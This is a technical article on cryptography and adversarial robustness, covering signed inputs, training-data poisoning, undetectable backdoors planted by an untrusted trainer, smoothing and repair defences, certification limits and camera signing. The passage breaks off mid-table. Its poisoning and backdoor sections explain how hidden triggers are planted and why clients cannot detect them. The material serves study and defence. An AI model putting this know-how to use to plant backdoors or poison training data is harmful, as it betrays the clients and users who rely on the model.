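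Signing can create a separation even for a task with independent coordinates. Suppose, with numbers that are not from the papers, that the inputs are a million fair coin tosses and a classifier outputs each of two labels half the time. By the bound of Etesami and colleagues, at least 98% of inputs can be given the other label by flipping at most 4,604 bits, and without signatures an efficient attacker can find those flips. Suppose each input also carries a 384-bit signature and a verification key, encoded in 50,000 bits with a code that corrects 10% of errors. Efficient attackers limited to 5,000 flips can then succeed only when the classifier already errs or they forge a signature, whereas unbounded attackers succeed at least 98% of the time with 4,988 flips. The signature and key make the input only 5% longer.

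### Poisoning the training data

Signatures don't help in the same way against poisoning, where the attacker changes the training data instead of the test input. The training examples are independent of each other, even if the bits within each signed example are strongly dependent. A training set of $m$ examples is therefore an input with $m$ independent coordinates, each a whole example with its signature, key and label.

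Mahloujifar and Mahmoody apply the same attack to these coordinates. In place of the classifier's error region, the attacker picks some bad outcome of training, such as a classifier that mislabels a particular test input or one whose risk exceeds a chosen level. It goes through the examples in order and estimates the chance of the bad outcome by completing the training set at random and running the learner. If the outcome initially has probability $\mu$, the attack raises this to $\rho$ and replaces on average at most

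$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

examples. All the replacements are correctly labelled examples from the same distribution. With fresh keys, the attacker can generate and sign them itself, so a check of every signature in the training set would find nothing wrong.

The sharper bound applies here too. Suppose a learner trains on 60,000 examples and mislabels a certain test image for 10% of possible training sets. An attacker can make this mistake almost certain by replacing about 526 examples on average, less than 1% of the training set. The image doesn't have to be changed at test time, so its signature is still valid when the classifier mislabels it.

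The theorem has three requirements that limit what it implies for signed tasks:

- The bad outcome must already occur with noticeable probability on clean data. The attack makes an occasional failure frequent, but it can't produce one that clean data never causes. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give this as the reason why their result doesn't contradict learners with proven resistance to poisoning. Etesami and colleagues give a different reason: those learners either estimate the parameters of a distribution or limit the overall risk, whereas the attack makes one chosen bad outcome more likely.
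- The learner must be deterministic, a restriction that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) state in the abstract of the published version. A learner that tosses a coin and outputs a bad classifier on heads fails half the time whatever the data, so no poisoning attack can raise that probability.
- The attacker must be able to run the learner, obtain correct labels and draw new examples. Each estimate involves many training runs, so the attack is out of reach for a model that takes days to train.

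A fixed key can be used to stop the attacker from introducing new examples, although the papers do not discuss this defence. Suppose the key's holder signs each training example together with its label and its position in the training set, and issues only one example for each position. The attacker then has no valid replacement for any of them. The label must be signed too because the signature in the rejecting construction covers only $x$ and would not reveal a changed label.

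### Limiting the change to each coordinate

Hamming distance counts how many coordinates change but ignores how much each one changes. Research on images often lets an attacker change every pixel, but none by more than some $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues note that the theorem about independent coordinates did not cover this kind of perturbation. Their constructions use Hamming distance, but the rejecting construction can be adapted as follows, although the adaptation is not in their paper.

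A construction with real-valued coordinates can store each bit as a positive or negative value, whose size is the bit's amplitude. Suppose it stores the signature bits as $\pm\varepsilon/2$ and the verification-key bits as $\pm 1$, with $\varepsilon < 1$. The classifier reads each bit by its sign and checks the signature on the exact digital values of the image.

An attacker limited to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ can't change the sign of any key coordinate, since that takes a change of at least 1. Rounding each value to the nearer of $-1$ and $1$ therefore recovers the key, so the construction needs no error-correcting code. The rest of the proof of Theorem 8 is unchanged, so the adversarial risk against efficient attackers is still at most $\alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n)$.

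An unbounded attacker can flip a signature coordinate between $+\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$ with a change of exactly $\varepsilon$. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can rewrite the whole signature, however long it is. If some image within $\varepsilon$ of the original fools $h$, the attacker can find it, forge a signature for it and put both into the input. The construction's adversarial risk against this attacker is therefore at least the risk of $h$ against unbounded attackers with the same limit. The forged values have the same amplitude as an honest signer's, so their amplitude doesn't reveal the forgery.

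Ordinary pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, so key bits can be stored as 0 or 255 and signature bits as 124 or 132. If the nearest mislabelled image differs by at most 8 levels in every pixel, the separation holds for perturbation limits from 8 to 127 levels per pixel. This encoding needs neither a code nor a short signature, so with ML-DSA-44, a lattice scheme with 19,360-bit signatures, the input needs only 30,640 coordinates instead of at least 213,864 bits. However, noise of more than 4 levels in a single signature pixel can cause a rejection.

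The always-answering construction does not carry over as easily, because it relies on the attacker being unable to damage all $n$ copies of the signature. This limit allows changes to every copy, so an efficient attacker can overwrite them all with random bits and turn each 1 into a 0. A separation without rejection is still possible for a deliberately weak classifier. Each input stores the label $y$ and a value $f(r)$ at amplitude 1, where $f$ is one-way and $r$ is random, and a string of zeros at amplitude $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier outputs $y$ unless $f$ maps the low-amplitude string to the stored value, when it outputs the opposite label. Only an unbounded attacker can find such a string.

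### The cost in Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the length of the signature matters again, but less than in Hamming distance. If all $\ell$ signature bits have to change by $\varepsilon$, the cost is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ell}$. Changing the sign of one key bit costs at least 1. Without a code, the guarantee against efficient attackers therefore ends at a budget of 1. With a code of length $n$, more than $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ signs have to change, which costs more than $\sqrt{\mathsf{er} \cdot n}$. If the nearest mislabelled image is at distance $b$, the separation covers every budget $B$ with

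$$\sqrt{b^2 + \varepsilon^2 \ell} \le B \le \sqrt{\mathsf{er} \cdot n}.$$

In the worked example, the nearest mislabelled image differs in 12 black or white pixels. If black and white pixels have the values 0 and 1, then $b = \sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 384-bit signature raises the required budget only to about 4.0, and the 8,192-bit codeword protects the key against budgets up to 28.6. With ML-DSA-44 signatures, the unbounded attacker needs a budget of at most 14.3. A 40,000-bit codeword is long enough to hold the ML-DSA-44 key and protects it against budgets up to 63. A separation in Hamming distance requires a codeword of at least 193,720 bits.

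The next table compares the perturbation needed to rewrite the signature with the perturbation needed to change the decoded key. The input contains the image in addition to the signature. In the first row, amplitude makes no difference because Hamming distance counts a tiny change as much as a large one.

| Distance | Rewriting the whole signature | Changing the key without a code | Changing the key with a code |
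|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed coordinates | $\ell$ | 1 | more than $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ |
| Sum of the changes | $\varepsilon\ell$ | 1 | more than $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ |
| Euclidean | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ell}$ | 1 | more than $\sqrt{\mathsf{er} \cdot n}$ |
| Largest single change | $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 |

All these limits apply to the signed data. Changes to the physical scene before a camera signs the picture are a different problem.

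For inputs without signatures, the known efficient attacks also depend on how distance is measured. Etesami and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. If distance is the sum of the changes, their attack again needs a budget of about $\sqrt{n}$. They translate each Gaussian number into a string of $n$ bits whose number of ones encodes its value, attack the bits, and translate back.

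In Euclidean distance, Etesami and colleagues obtain a budget of about $n^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Almost all the coordinates are at most about $\sqrt{\log n}$ in size, so changing roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of them moves the input by roughly $n^{1/4}$, up to the same factors. But adversarial examples exist much closer. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error, whatever the dimension. For a million coordinates, $n^{1/4}$ is about 32 even before the logarithmic factors. Etesami and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight. Between the two distances, nearly every input has an adversarial example within reach, but their results leave open whether computational hardness could protect a classifier with a constant error rate.

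## What does a separation imply for testing and certifying robustness?

Evaluators usually either attack a classifier and count the successes, or try to prove that it has no adversarial examples. On a task with a separation, they reach opposite conclusions depending on which method they use. In the signed majority task, for example, consider the classifier that checks the signature and outputs the first bit. Every input has an adversarial example at most 385 flips away, yet efficient attackers almost never find one, even with a budget of 819 flips. An evaluator would see every attack fail but couldn't prove that no adversarial example lies within 819 flips, because that is false for every input. So failed attacks don't show that adversarial examples are absent, and a classifier without a certificate may still be safe against every attacker it will meet.

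### How far failed attacks can mislead

Attacks can measure robustness well on ordinary networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on small image classifiers and compared the results with the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Together the attacks overestimated this distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

On the signed digit in the worked example, the same method would give an estimate more than nine times too high. The nearest adversarial example is at most 396 flips away, but the only efficient attack described so far, swapping the key, takes about 3,700 flips. Running more attacks of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

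An evaluator who understands the task can use little computation to find out what an unbounded attacker could do, although Garg and colleagues do not mention this. Anyone can generate examples for the rejecting construction, so the evaluator can generate one and keep its signing key. The evaluator then finds an image that the classifier mislabels and signs it with that key, which produces an adversarial example about 204 flips from the original. An evaluator who receives finished examples doesn't have the key and can't run this test, so the result of an evaluation depends on who knows the signing key as well as on computing power.

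### A model that only the key holder can fool

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir) studies the case in which a model's trainer keeps such a key. A client, such as a bank, pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds the key change the output on any input by altering the input slightly.

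The paper defines what it means for the client not to notice. Let $h_n$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde{h}_n$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every polynomial-time algorithm $D$ that can only query the classifier satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[D^{h_n} = 1] - \Pr[D^{\tilde{h}_n} = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

White-box undetectability demands the same when $D$ can read the model's complete description, including all its weights.

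Non-replicability concerns outsiders who see the backdoor in use. The definition compares two efficient attackers who both have the model. One may also submit inputs to the key holder and receive altered versions, while the other may not. An attacker wins by producing two nearby inputs with different outputs, and the altered one must not be a version that the key holder supplied. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with this help, some attacker without it does almost as well:

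$$\Pr[\text{wins with help}] - \Pr[\text{wins without help}] \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The definition is comparative because a model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find, so a requirement that every outsider fail could be impossible to meet.

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof needs a stronger kind of signature scheme than the rejecting construction does. A second valid signature on the same image was harmless in that construction, but with the backdoor it would give an outsider a new altered input, so the scheme must also prevent outsiders from producing one. One-way functions are enough to build such schemes.

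Suppose the honest procedure always produces classifiers without adversarial examples. The backdoored version then has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient outsider can find one. A short calculation based on the paper's argument shows that this limits certification. If an efficient tester that only makes queries certifies the honest classifier with probability $p$, it must certify the backdoored one with probability at least $p - \mathrm{negl}(n)$, and that certificate is false. Such a tester can therefore almost never issue false certificates only if it almost never certifies the honest classifier.

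Many certification methods, however, use the model's weights, and the paper acknowledges that someone who inspects the signature-based model may discover the backdoor. It also gives white-box undetectable backdoors for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, but these are replicable, meaning that an outsider who sees one altered input can use the backdoor on any other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for one of these two kinds of network, outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder's.

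One result on tampered networks covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, with some restrictions on the other layers. Even an unbounded observer who sees every weight can hardly distinguish a tampered network from an honest one. Here an adversarial example is a pair of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, rather than similar inputs that produce different outputs. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. Tampering only gives the trainer access to them. A network that nobody designed as a cryptographic system can therefore have adversarial examples that are infeasible to find.

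### The same signatures, used for the opposite purpose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* compares its use of signatures to create adversarial examples with the work of Garg and colleagues, who use signatures to mitigate them. It adds that a non-replicable backdoor can also be seen as a way to build a model whose adversarial examples only an inefficient attacker can find, and calls for more research on the connection.

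The rejecting construction protects a classifier that was easy to fool, whereas a backdoor can weaken one that nobody could fool. The backdoored classifier is vulnerable to unbounded attackers and the key holder, but other efficient attackers gain almost nothing. This separates the two kinds of robustness on ordinary, unsigned inputs, though the client would have been better off with the original classifier.

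An attacker who controls only the labels of some training data can't obtain this advantage. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor whose triggering inputs are chosen by a secret rule that influences training only through labels. If training on those labels installs the rule in the model, a defender with equally many labelled examples can reconstruct it by running the same procedure, and training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get. To hold a key in the sense of the 2022 theorem, an attacker must control something besides the labels, such as the weights or the randomness used in training.

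### Smoothing at prediction time

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT lecture in April, describe two ways to do this each time the model makes a prediction. The simpler one, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote. For a model $M$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the smoothed classifier is

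$$S(x) = \arg\max_y \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}[M(x + \eta) = y].$$

Let $p_y$ be the winning label's share of the vote, and suppose it exceeds 1/2. A 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter states that $S$ gives the same label to every input within Euclidean distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_y)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 99% gives a radius of 1.16, a share of 90% gives 0.64, and a share of 60% gives only 0.13.

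The theorem assumes nothing about $M$, and its guarantee holds against unbounded attackers, though in practice the user estimates $p_y$ from a finite number of noisy copies, which adds a small chance of error. The theorem guarantees only that the label is constant within the radius, not that it is correct. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model in a whole region around a chosen input, so that the vote returns the wrong label. Perturbations larger than the radius can still change the label. More noise can extend the radius, but it also blurs the differences between classes and lowers accuracy.

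*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proves that smoothing preserves accuracy under assumptions about the true function instead of the model. Smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the average error if outputs lie between −1 and 1, inputs are uniform on a region of $d$-dimensional space, and the true function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The paper warns that a trainer who knows $\sigma$ in advance can prepare a backdoor that uses larger perturbations.

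Smoothing would make the signed digit classifier very stable but useless, because it would reject every legitimate input. None of these works considers this case, but even the 0.1% bit noise discussed earlier would make the classifier reject about 69% of each input's noisy copies, so rejection would win the vote.

### Correct answers from a corrupted model

Smoothing fails when the trainer has corrupted the neighbourhood of an input, because every query falls in that neighbourhood. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by querying the model at random inputs elsewhere and computing the answer from the model's outputs.

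A small example shows the principle. The true function is $f(x) = 3x + 2$ modulo 7, and the model is correct except at $x = 4$, where it outputs 5 instead of 0. To find $f(4)$, the user picks a random $b$, queries the model at $4 + b$ and $4 + 2b$, and computes

$$2M(4 + b) - M(4 + 2b) \pmod 7.$$

For $b = 1$, the model correctly returns 3 at $x = 5$ and 6 at $x = 6$, so the result is $2 \cdot 3 - 6 = 0$. The method fails only for $b = 0$, which has probability 1/7, so repeating it and taking the most common result gives the right answer. The trainer can't prevent this by corrupting the queried points, because each is equally likely to be any input, and corrupting enough inputs to defeat the method would make the model visibly inaccurate.

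Vafa and colleagues give the general version for polynomials of degree $k$ over a finite field. The user queries $k + 1$ points on a random line through the input and fits a polynomial in one variable to the results. If the model errs on at most a fraction $1/(3(k+1))$ of inputs, the queried values are all correct with probability at least 2/3.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to real-valued inputs, where they must choose the points on the line so that each one is still uniformly distributed. For a linear target in $n$ variables, the method needs no labelled data and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of samples proportional to $n$. But extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ at every input, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs.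 With 1,000 variables and $\delta = 0.2$, the allowed error on those inputs is 0.00001. For polynomials of degree $k$, the magnification grows to $n^{O(k)}$.

The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the client can check on a modest number of samples. It also requires the true labels to be close to a linear function or low-degree polynomial on a known input distribution, and in general the client has to take this on trust. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no defence of this kind works for every distribution.

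In April 2026, Vafa and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown what mathematical structure a task needs for such repairs, how well the repairs work in practice, and whether natural language has any usable structure of this kind. They also describe a preventive method in which the trainer proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure with randomness from an honest party. These proofs still require too much computation for large models, and they don't stop a trainer from using false data.

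### Certificates against efficient attackers

Smoothing and repair replace the classifier's answers. Garg and colleagues suggest changing the certificate instead, using "computational variants" that cover only efficient attackers. These might give better guarantees for classifiers that people already use. Their paper discusses this in only a few sentences, and the details below are not theirs.

Such a certificate has to concern inputs drawn at random after the attacker is fixed, as in the security game, and can't apply to one fixed input. If a fixed input $x$ has an adversarial example $x'$ within the budget, a program that prints $x'$ is an efficient attacker that succeeds on $x$. Ruling out every efficient attacker at $x$ would therefore mean showing that $x$ has no adversarial example within the budget.

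For the signed digits, the proof of Theorem 8 supplies most of a certificate for budgets up to 819. An evaluator only has to estimate the ordinary risk $\alpha$ on untouched images. If the classifier mislabels 150 out of 10,000, then $\alpha$ is at most about 1.7% with 95% confidence. The certified upper bound on an attacker's chance of success would then be 1.7% plus the chance of a forgery. The evaluator has measured the first term, but the second depends on an unproved assumption about the signature scheme, so a later break of the scheme would void the certificate.

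Any proof of a separation will probably need assumptions of this kind, because under the conditions of Theorem 18 an unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

Worst-case hardness is also not enough for a computational certificate, which needs a reduction showing that attacks on the particular classifier are hard on typical inputs. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an input has an adversarial example is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from sums, multiplication by constants and the function $\max(x, 0)$. Proving that none exists is therefore coNP-complete. But these results show only that the problem is hard for some networks and inputs, and real attacks routinely succeed on trained networks. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow such a reduction.

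Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence that combines the two kinds of protection. At prediction time, it runs an exact attack on each input to check whether a different label lies within distance $\varepsilon$. Attacks within $\varepsilon$ are then impossible, and computing larger ones is hard for a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder than NP. This hardness is again only in the worst case, and the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for each prediction.

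*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) weakens certificates in another way, so that they take less computation. It allows a fast substitute to approve some inputs wrongly, as long as the average rate of false approvals stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the limit, however much computation went into finding it. It would therefore be of little use for the signed majority classifier at a budget of 819, where every input has an adversarial example and every approval is false. At the 5% level, the substitute could approve at most 5% of inputs, even though efficient attackers would almost never succeed on any input.

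## Can signatures also separate parties by how much data they have?

The constructions so far separate parties by computing power or by who holds a key. In the October 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use signatures to separate parties by how many examples they have drawn. The source of the examples holds one fixed signing key, and each example can give whoever draws it one new signature. Efficient parties can't forge signatures, so an efficient party that holds 500 different ones must have drawn at least 500 examples.

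Garg and colleagues avoided a fixed key partly because only its holder can generate examples. The token task depends on this restriction, since with fresh keys anyone could generate unlimited examples, and the number drawn from the source would no longer measure how much data a party has.

### A task with levels

Every input has a level $\ell$ and contains one signature and a proof that its maker knew $\ell$ distinct signatures. A correct answer repeats the signature and proves knowledge of at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$ signatures, so an input of level 9 needs an answer of level 12 or higher. Answers have the same format as inputs, so an answer can serve as a new input at a higher level. Half of natural inputs are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and fewer than one in a million are above level 20.

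Each signature is on the same message combined with a fresh random string, so that the signatures differ. As with the signature-based backdoors, the scheme must also stop people from turning one valid signature into another, because here the new signature would be a counterfeit token.

The proofs are succinct zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof shows that its maker knows something, such as 10,000 signatures, without revealing any of it. The proof stays short however many signatures it covers, so inputs of every level can have the same length. Hiding the signatures also stops parties from pooling them. If a model's answers listed 10,000 signatures openly, an attacker with 2,500 others could combine them and pose a question of level 12,500. With zero-knowledge proofs, the attacker can pass on the model's proof or prove that it knows its own 2,500 signatures, but it can't combine the two into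 a proof of 12,500.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove a lemma that an efficient party given $s$ signatures, along with proofs of level at most $\ell_{\max}$, can produce a valid proof above level $\max(s, \ell_{\max})$ with only negligible probability. The proofs it receives reveal nothing about the signatures behind them, so the party would not notice if those proofs were all made from one pool of $\max(s, \ell_{\max})$ signatures that included its own. If the party then proved knowledge of more signatures than the pool contains, an extraction algorithm could recover them from its computation. At least one would be a forgery, because it would lie outside the pool.

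Half of the natural inputs are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without seeing either. This hides an input's level but still lets a model answer it. Without encryption, a question of level 10,000 would be immediately recognizable among natural inputs.

### Driving a published model past its level

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) developed this contest format for classification in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, with explicit limits on both sides' resources. The defender publishes a model and a flagging rule, keeping only a string secret, and the attacker then submits any inputs it likes. The attacker succeeds if the model is often wrong on these inputs while the rule flags them about as often as natural ones.

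Suppose that the defender trains on $K = 10{,}000$ samples and, ignoring constants, that each sample yields one signature. The model then can't prove knowledge of more than 10,000 signatures. The attacker starts with a question of level 1 and feeds each answer back as the next question. If the model always gives the lowest acceptable answer, the levels are

$$1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 6,\ 9,\ 12,\ 16,\ 20,\ 25,\ \dots$$

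Every two correct answers raise the level from one square number to the next, first from $k^2$ to $k^2 + k$ and then to $(k+1)^2$. After 198 correct answers the level is $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and the next answer would have to prove knowledge of 10,100 signatures. The model must therefore fail on one of the first 199 questions. Higher answers would only make it fail sooner. This count is not in the paper, which uses a looser bound. In general the attack takes about $2\sqrt{K}$ questions.

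The attacker also has to encrypt its final question to hide the question's level. A model might answer encrypted questions better than unencrypted ones, so the attacker needs to test it on encrypted questions and read the encrypted answers. The task therefore uses identity-based encryption, in which any string can serve as a public key. Each encrypted example comes with the decryption key for an unrelated string. The attacker encrypts its test questions under strings whose keys it has collected, so it can decrypt and check the answers.

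At each level, the attacker repeats the test many times with new encryptions. If every test at some level fails, the model almost certainly answers such questions correctly at most half the time. The attacker then submits a new encryption of that question with probability 1/2 and an ordinary unencrypted input otherwise, which matches the natural mixture. The model is wrong on at least about a quarter of these submissions, and no efficient rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

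### Answering after seeing the input

An active defence computes a new answer after the attacker's input arrives, instead of using the published model's answer. In the example, the trainer publishes only proofs and keeps its 10,000 signatures. By the lemma, an attacker with no more samples than the trainer can't pose a valid question above level 10,000. Answering the hardest possible question therefore takes 10,100 signatures. The defender draws 100 fresh samples, adds their signatures to the ones it kept, and proves knowledge of all 10,100. This proof works for every level up to 10,000, so the defender doesn't need to know the level of an encrypted question.

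Theorem 8 of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (unrelated to Garg and colleagues' theorem of the same number) states both results for every polynomial sample size $K \ge n$:

- An active defence with $K$ training samples and $O(\sqrt{K})$ fresh ones has only negligible error against efficient attackers that draw at most $K/4$ samples.
- For every published model trained efficiently on at most $K$ samples, an attacker with $O(\sqrt{K}\log^2 n)$ samples causes an error rate of at least $1/4 - \mathrm{negl}(n)$ without detection.

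With the constants included, a defender that trains on 10,000 samples keeps 2,500 signatures. After seeing the input, it draws 400 more samples and uses 50 of their signatures, which gives exactly the 2,550 that a question of level 2,500 requires. The limit on the attacker's samples is essential because someone with 20,000 signatures could pose a question of level 20,000 without using the model.

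The timing of the fresh samples matters less than their secrecy. Gluch and Goldwasser point out in the 2025 version of the work that the trainer could draw the samples in advance and store them privately, with the same guarantees. They count the sampling as part of answering because they consider this closer to practice. If the trainer instead used the extra 100 signatures in the published model, an attacker could drive that model to level 10,100, and the hardest question would need 10,201.

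The theorem covers only one exchange, but the same problem would return if the contest continued. The attacker could submit the defender's level-10,100 answer as its next question, and the defender would need another 101 signatures. The defender would need about 100 new samples for each further round.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss relate their result to reports that language models resist attacks better when they use more computation per answer. They acknowledge that their active defences do not build on the published model. The example therefore shows that a separate computation can help, but not that a model becomes more robust by reasoning for longer.

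### How the task differs from signed classification

Unlike Garg and colleagues' game, the token task has no original input and no budget, so the construction doesn't need an error-correcting code to protect the key. Every input includes a copy of the verification key, but the task checks proofs against the original key, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the copy. Malformed questions don't help the attacker either, because the task counts any answer to them as correct.

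A question in the token task also has many correct answers instead of a single label, because any valid proof of a high enough level counts as correct.

The token task compares efficient parties by how many samples they draw instead of how much computing time they use. The limit on computing power is still necessary, because an unbounded party could forge as many signatures as it wanted without drawing a sample.

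The token task needs much stronger assumptions than Garg and colleagues' separation, for which one-way functions are enough. One-way functions are also enough for the token task's signatures, but they are not known to be enough for its proofs and encryption. Even public-key encryption is not enough to build fully homomorphic encryption if the construction uses it only as a black box. The lemma also assumes that an algorithm can extract the signatures from any successful prover. This assumption is implausible in its most general form if a strong kind of program obfuscation exists, but Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss note that their proof needs it only for provers whose extra information is harmless.

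### Why the same gap cannot occur in classification

In the paper's second task, levels count the steps of a long computation that parallel processing can't speed up. A correct answer must extend the computation by about $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps. This separates published models from active defences by running time. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss argue that no classification task can have such a separation.

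If a classification task has an active defence, a defender can publish the same model $f$ and use the active defence as a hidden check. Before the attacker moves, the defender tosses a secret coin to choose a rule for flagging inputs. On heads, the rule flags any input that the active defence would flag. On tails, it flags any input $x$ for which the active defence's answer differs from $f(x)$.

If an attacker makes $f$ wrong 25% of the time and the active defence answers nearly all of these inputs correctly, the defence must disagree with $f$ on nearly 25% of the attacker's inputs, because each input has only one correct label. On natural inputs both are almost always right, so they rarely disagree, and the tails check can therefore detect the attack. If the active defence relies on flagging the attacker's inputs instead of answering them correctly, the heads check detects the attack. The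 new defence takes about as much computation as training and answering together, which is barely more than training alone.

The argument also covers samples, but it needs one extra step that is not in the paper. An active defence draws its fresh samples after seeing the input, while a published defence must fix its rule beforehand. The defender can instead draw the samples early and keep them in its secret string. The attacker can't see them and $f$ doesn't depend on them, so the outcome is the same as if the defender had drawn them later. The total is $K + \sqrt{K}$ samples, ignoring constants. A defender with a limit of 10,000 can train on 9,900 and hold back 100.

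Therefore, no classification task can have an active defence of this kind for every $K$ if every published defence fails on it. For a single value of $K$, the argument does not rule out a difference that comes only from the extra $\sqrt{K}$ samples.

The argument doesn't apply to the token task because two different answers can both be correct. For example, the model might prove knowledge of 2,000 signatures and the active defence might prove knowledge of 10,100. If the input were unencrypted, the rule could check the model's proof directly. When the input is encrypted, the rule can still compute whether the answer is valid, but the result is also encrypted, and the defender lacks the key to read it.

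### Separating attackers by their data

In some classification tasks, the amount of data an attacker has makes no difference to robustness. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give the example of labelling numbers 1 if they are at or above an unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. The defender keeps its training examples secret and flags every input between the highest one labelled 0 and the lowest one labelled 1. The model can err only in this gap, so the rule flags all its errors, even against attackers with unlimited data and computing power. Natural inputs rarely fall in the gap, so the rule rarely flags them.

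Signatures can nevertheless separate attackers by data in classification, under the rules of Garg and colleagues' game, because the copying attack on a fixed key requires drawing a suitable example. In the signed majority task with a fixed key, suppose that 00000 appears in only one of every 1,000 examples and that the attacker may change 389 bits, enough to replace the message and its signature. (This example is not from a source.)

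An attacker that receives a signed 11111 and draws no examples has to forge a signature to fool a classifier that checks them. If it draws $q$ examples, it finds a signed 00000 to copy with probability

$$1 - 0.999^q,$$

which is about 10% for 100 examples and 99% for 5,000. The copy is identical to a genuine input, so every classifier that labels genuine inputs correctly gives it the label 0. This separation needs only one-way functions, and it doesn't conflict with the argument about active defences because it compares attackers with one another.

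## Could real inputs be signed, and what would that protect?

Ordinary photographs carry no signatures. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their construction modifies a natural task, and they leave open whether an unmodified task, such as image classification, can be robust only against efficient attackers. The narrower question of what a classifier would gain if cameras signed their photographs is easier to answer. Some cameras already do this so that viewers can check where a picture came from, and a classifier could run the same check.

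### What a camera signs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signing media. In its January specification, C2PA (2026) describes a camera that attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each photograph. The camera works in four steps:

1. It records information about itself, makes a thumbnail, and computes a cryptographic hash of the image file.
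2. It lists these items, with a hash of each, in a document called a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the claim, the signature and the listed items in the image file.

The image hash has to skip the bytes that hold the manifest, because the camera computes the hash before it finishes the manifest.

The camera signs every picture with the private key, so the key is normally stored inside the camera. A certificate in the file states who owns the verification key, and a certificate authority signs that statement. C2PA (2025) uses the same kind of certificate as secure websites and keeps a list of trusted authorities. To verify a photograph, a program checks the signature and the certificate, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

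### Certificates instead of an error-correcting code

In the rejecting construction, an error-correcting code stops the attacker from replacing the verification key. Here the certificate does that, because the check fails unless a trusted authority has certified the key. The classifier only has to store the authorities' keys, so this is the fixed-key arrangement with certification added.

The following bound is not from C2PA. Suppose the authorities have certified $N$ cameras, and an efficient attacker submits an image that none of them signed. If the check passes, the attacker has forged a certificate, forged a signature under one of the $N$ camera keys, or found a new image whose hash matches a signed one. A reduction has to guess in advance which camera key the attacker will break, which costs a factor of $N$:

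$$\Pr[\text{unsigned image passes}] \le \varepsilon_{\text{cert}} + N\,\varepsilon_{\text{cam}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}}.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the best efficient attacker's chance of succeeding at one of the three, and $\varepsilon_{\text{cam}}$ is that chance for a single given camera. With a million cameras and $\varepsilon_{\text{cam}} = 2^{-128}$, the middle term is about $2^{-108}$. The bound holds no matter how many pixels the attacker changes.

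An unbounded attacker can still forge signatures. After changing $b$ bits of an uncompressed image, it has to update the image's hash, the hash of the item that contains it, and the signature. With 256-bit hashes and a 512-bit signature, this takes at most $b + 1{,}024$ bit changes in total, excluding an optional timestamp. An efficient attacker limited to the same number of changes can't substitute another genuine signed photograph, because it would typically differ in millions of bits. Signing therefore separates robustness against efficient attackers from robustness against unbounded ones on real photographs, for any classifier that small digital changes can fool.

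### From the scene to the classifier

The signature protects a picture only from the moment the camera signs it until the classifier's computer checks it. An attacker who wants a car to misread a traffic sign can act before, during or after that interval:

| Where the attacker acts | Example | Result of the check |
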